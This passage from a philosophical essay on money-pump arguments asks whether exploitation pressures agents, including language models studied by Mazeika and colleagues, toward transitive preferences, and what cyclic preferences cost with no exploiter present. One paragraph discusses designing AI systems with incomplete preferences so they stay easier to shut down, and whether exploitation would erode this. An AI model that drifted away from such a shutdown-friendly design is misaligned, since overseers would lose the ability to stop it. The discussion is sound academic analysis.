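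If a model answered at random, a quarter of the sets would be cycles, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers to three questions are cyclic. The largest models produced cycles far less often than that. These results are for models available in early 2025, and the rate in newer ones may differ.

A model with a low rate of cycles could also still be exploited, because an exploiter can look for a cycle instead of picking three outcomes at random. 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million sets of three, so even if only one in 10,000 were a cycle, he would have about 2,000 to choose from. Many of these would probably be close calls that the model answers differently on different days, and nobody can charge an agent much for swapping outcomes it likes almost equally. To find out how exploitable a model is, we would have to measure how much it would give up at each step and check that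 it acts on its answers. Mazeika and colleagues did compare the models' rankings with their answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option a little over 60 per cent of the time.

No one exploited these models to make them consistent, either. Their answers had no consequences, and they had learned from large amounts of text, not from losses in a market. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' rankings become more alike as the models get larger, and they suggest that shared training data explains this. Larger models may also make fewer random errors. Shared training data or fewer errors could reduce the number of cycles without exploitation, as breeding success could for the fruit flies.

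The selection argument matters for AI partly because some researchers want to build systems whose preferences break one of the usual axioms. *On Money-Pump Arguments* mentions designs that would give systems incomplete preferences to make them easier to shut down. For some pairs of options, an agent with incomplete preferences neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them, like the person who couldn't compare an apple with an orange. If exploitation pushed every agent toward complete preferences, systems designed this way might not keep their incomplete ones.

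But exploitation seems to put less pressure on incomplete preferences than on cyclic ones. Gustafsson discusses the Conservative Approach, a rule that tells an agent to stick to her plan unless she prefers to depart from it. If the person with the fruit plans to swap the apple for the orange and stop there, the rule keeps her from paying a cent to get the apple back, since she doesn't prefer that to keeping the orange. She loses nothing and never acts against a preference. The rule doesn't help the coffee drinker, who does prefer to depart from her plan. Gustafsson objects that it is hard to see what would be irrational about departing from a plan when one has no preference either way. That is a good objection to the claim that rationality requires the rule. But it doesn't affect whether agents who follow the rule keep their money, and a designer can build the rule into an agent.

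### Why the proof doesn't support the prediction

Selection acts only on losses that happen. On the symptomatic reading, actual losses are irrelevant, so the rarity of exploiters is no objection. Gustafsson's Principle of Preferential Invulnerability implies that the coffee drinker's preferences are irrational even if she lives alone. But if she lives alone, *q* is zero, and so is her expected loss. The toy model then predicts that she will keep her preferences if changing them costs her anything.

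So a critic can't use the Upfront Money Pump to prove that cyclic preferences are irrational however rare exploiters are, and then cite the same proof as a reason to expect those preferences to disappear. The proof holds whether or not there are any exploiters, so it doesn't show how common they are. To make the prediction, the critic has to find out how often agents meet exploiters, how much they lose, and what disadvantages the alternatives have, all of which Gustafsson's argument was designed not to rely on.

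The proof could also change people's preferences directly. Someone who accepts it and wants to be rational may give up her cyclic preferences without ever losing money, and perhaps a sufficiently reflective machine would do the same. But she would be responding to the argument, and this could happen even if there were no exploiters. The proof would also affect only agents who accept its principles and care about conforming to them. Rabinowicz is clearly reflective enough to understand the proof, but he doubts that it shows cyclic preferences to be irrational. Someone who shares his doubts feels no pressure from it.

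Rewards for cyclic preferences would not show that transitive preferences are irrational either. Suppose the psychologist in Parfit's example travelled around, so that everyone had a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of meeting him and winning $100 for having cyclic preferences. Cyclic preferences would then bring in an average of $1 a year, and if nothing else were at stake, people would have a reason to acquire them. Over time, people with cyclic preferences might even outnumber the rest, but that would not make transitive preferences irrational. The same is true of the foraging animal, which gains energy by choosing in a circle and would lose energy by choosing in a fixed order.

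The pragmatic reading connects the two questions more easily, because on that reading the same losses make a cycle irrational and create the pressure to give it up. But then whether a cycle is irrational depends on other people. In the example where exploiters left the trade as their customers became scarce, everyone with a cycle expected to lose more by keeping it than by changing, until only one person in six still had one. The pragmatic reading implies that cycles were irrational at the start and acceptable by the end, although the people who kept them hadn't changed.

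The critic can therefore say that cyclic preferences are irrational for everyone, and stop using the money pump as evidence about how agents' preferences will change. Alternatively, she can base her argument on losses, predict that cycles will decline where losses are large, and accept that elsewhere they may be both stable and reasonable.

### Costs without an exploiter

A third possibility is that the money pump reveals an existing fault that does some harm by itself, just as an infection does damage whether or not anyone takes the patient's temperature. The symptomatic reading would then support a prediction after all, based on that harm rather than on exploitation.

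One candidate is the way people choose from a long list. Most of us compare the first two items, keep the better one, and compare it with the next until the list ends. Suppose the coffee drinker does this in a café that offers the three cups and also A⁻, the one-lump cup in a back room at five cents more. If she reads the menu in the order A, C, B, A⁻, she keeps three lumps (C) over one (A), then two (B) over three, and finally A⁻ over two. She pays five cents more for the one-lump coffee that was first on the menu, even though nobody arranged the menu to exploit her.

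She makes this mistake in only two of the 24 possible orders. If she goes to the café every day and reads the menu in a random order, she makes it about thirty times a year and wastes about $1.52. This is a small loss, but it is about two and a half times the $0.60 a year she would expect to lose with a one-in-a-hundred chance of meeting an exploiter like the dean. Someone with a transitive ranking never makes this mistake.

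She can avoid it by following the Uncovered-Choice Rule, but the rule takes more work. A person with transitive preferences can find the best of 500 options in 499 comparisons, because she can discard any option that loses once. A person whose preferences may contain cycles can't do that, and in the worst case she has to compare all 124,750 pairs. This hardly matters for someone choosing coffee. For a program that chooses from long lists thousands of times a day, the extra computation could be a good reason to have transitive preferences, even if the program never met another agent.

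Adopting transitive preferences has drawbacks too. To rank all possible boxes, the woman with the Christmas ornaments would have to decide how much a vivid red ball is worth compared with a vivid green one, which she may never have needed to do. The foraging animal would have to give up some of its food. The coffee drinker could avoid nearly all her waste by checking, before she pays, whether the menu lists the same cup at a lower price. That check is another form of wariness, and if it is easier than changing her preferences, she too would keep her cyclic preferences.

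If cycles are sometimes contradictory beliefs about which outcome is better, as Broome's view implies, they could cause a more serious kind of harm. Someone who ranks the three populations in a cycle has at least one false belief, and she might act on it and bring about the worse outcome even if nobody exploits her. Selection would not correct her, because it depends on money, offspring or a designer's approval, and she loses none of these if nobody in a position to reward or punish her knows which population is better.
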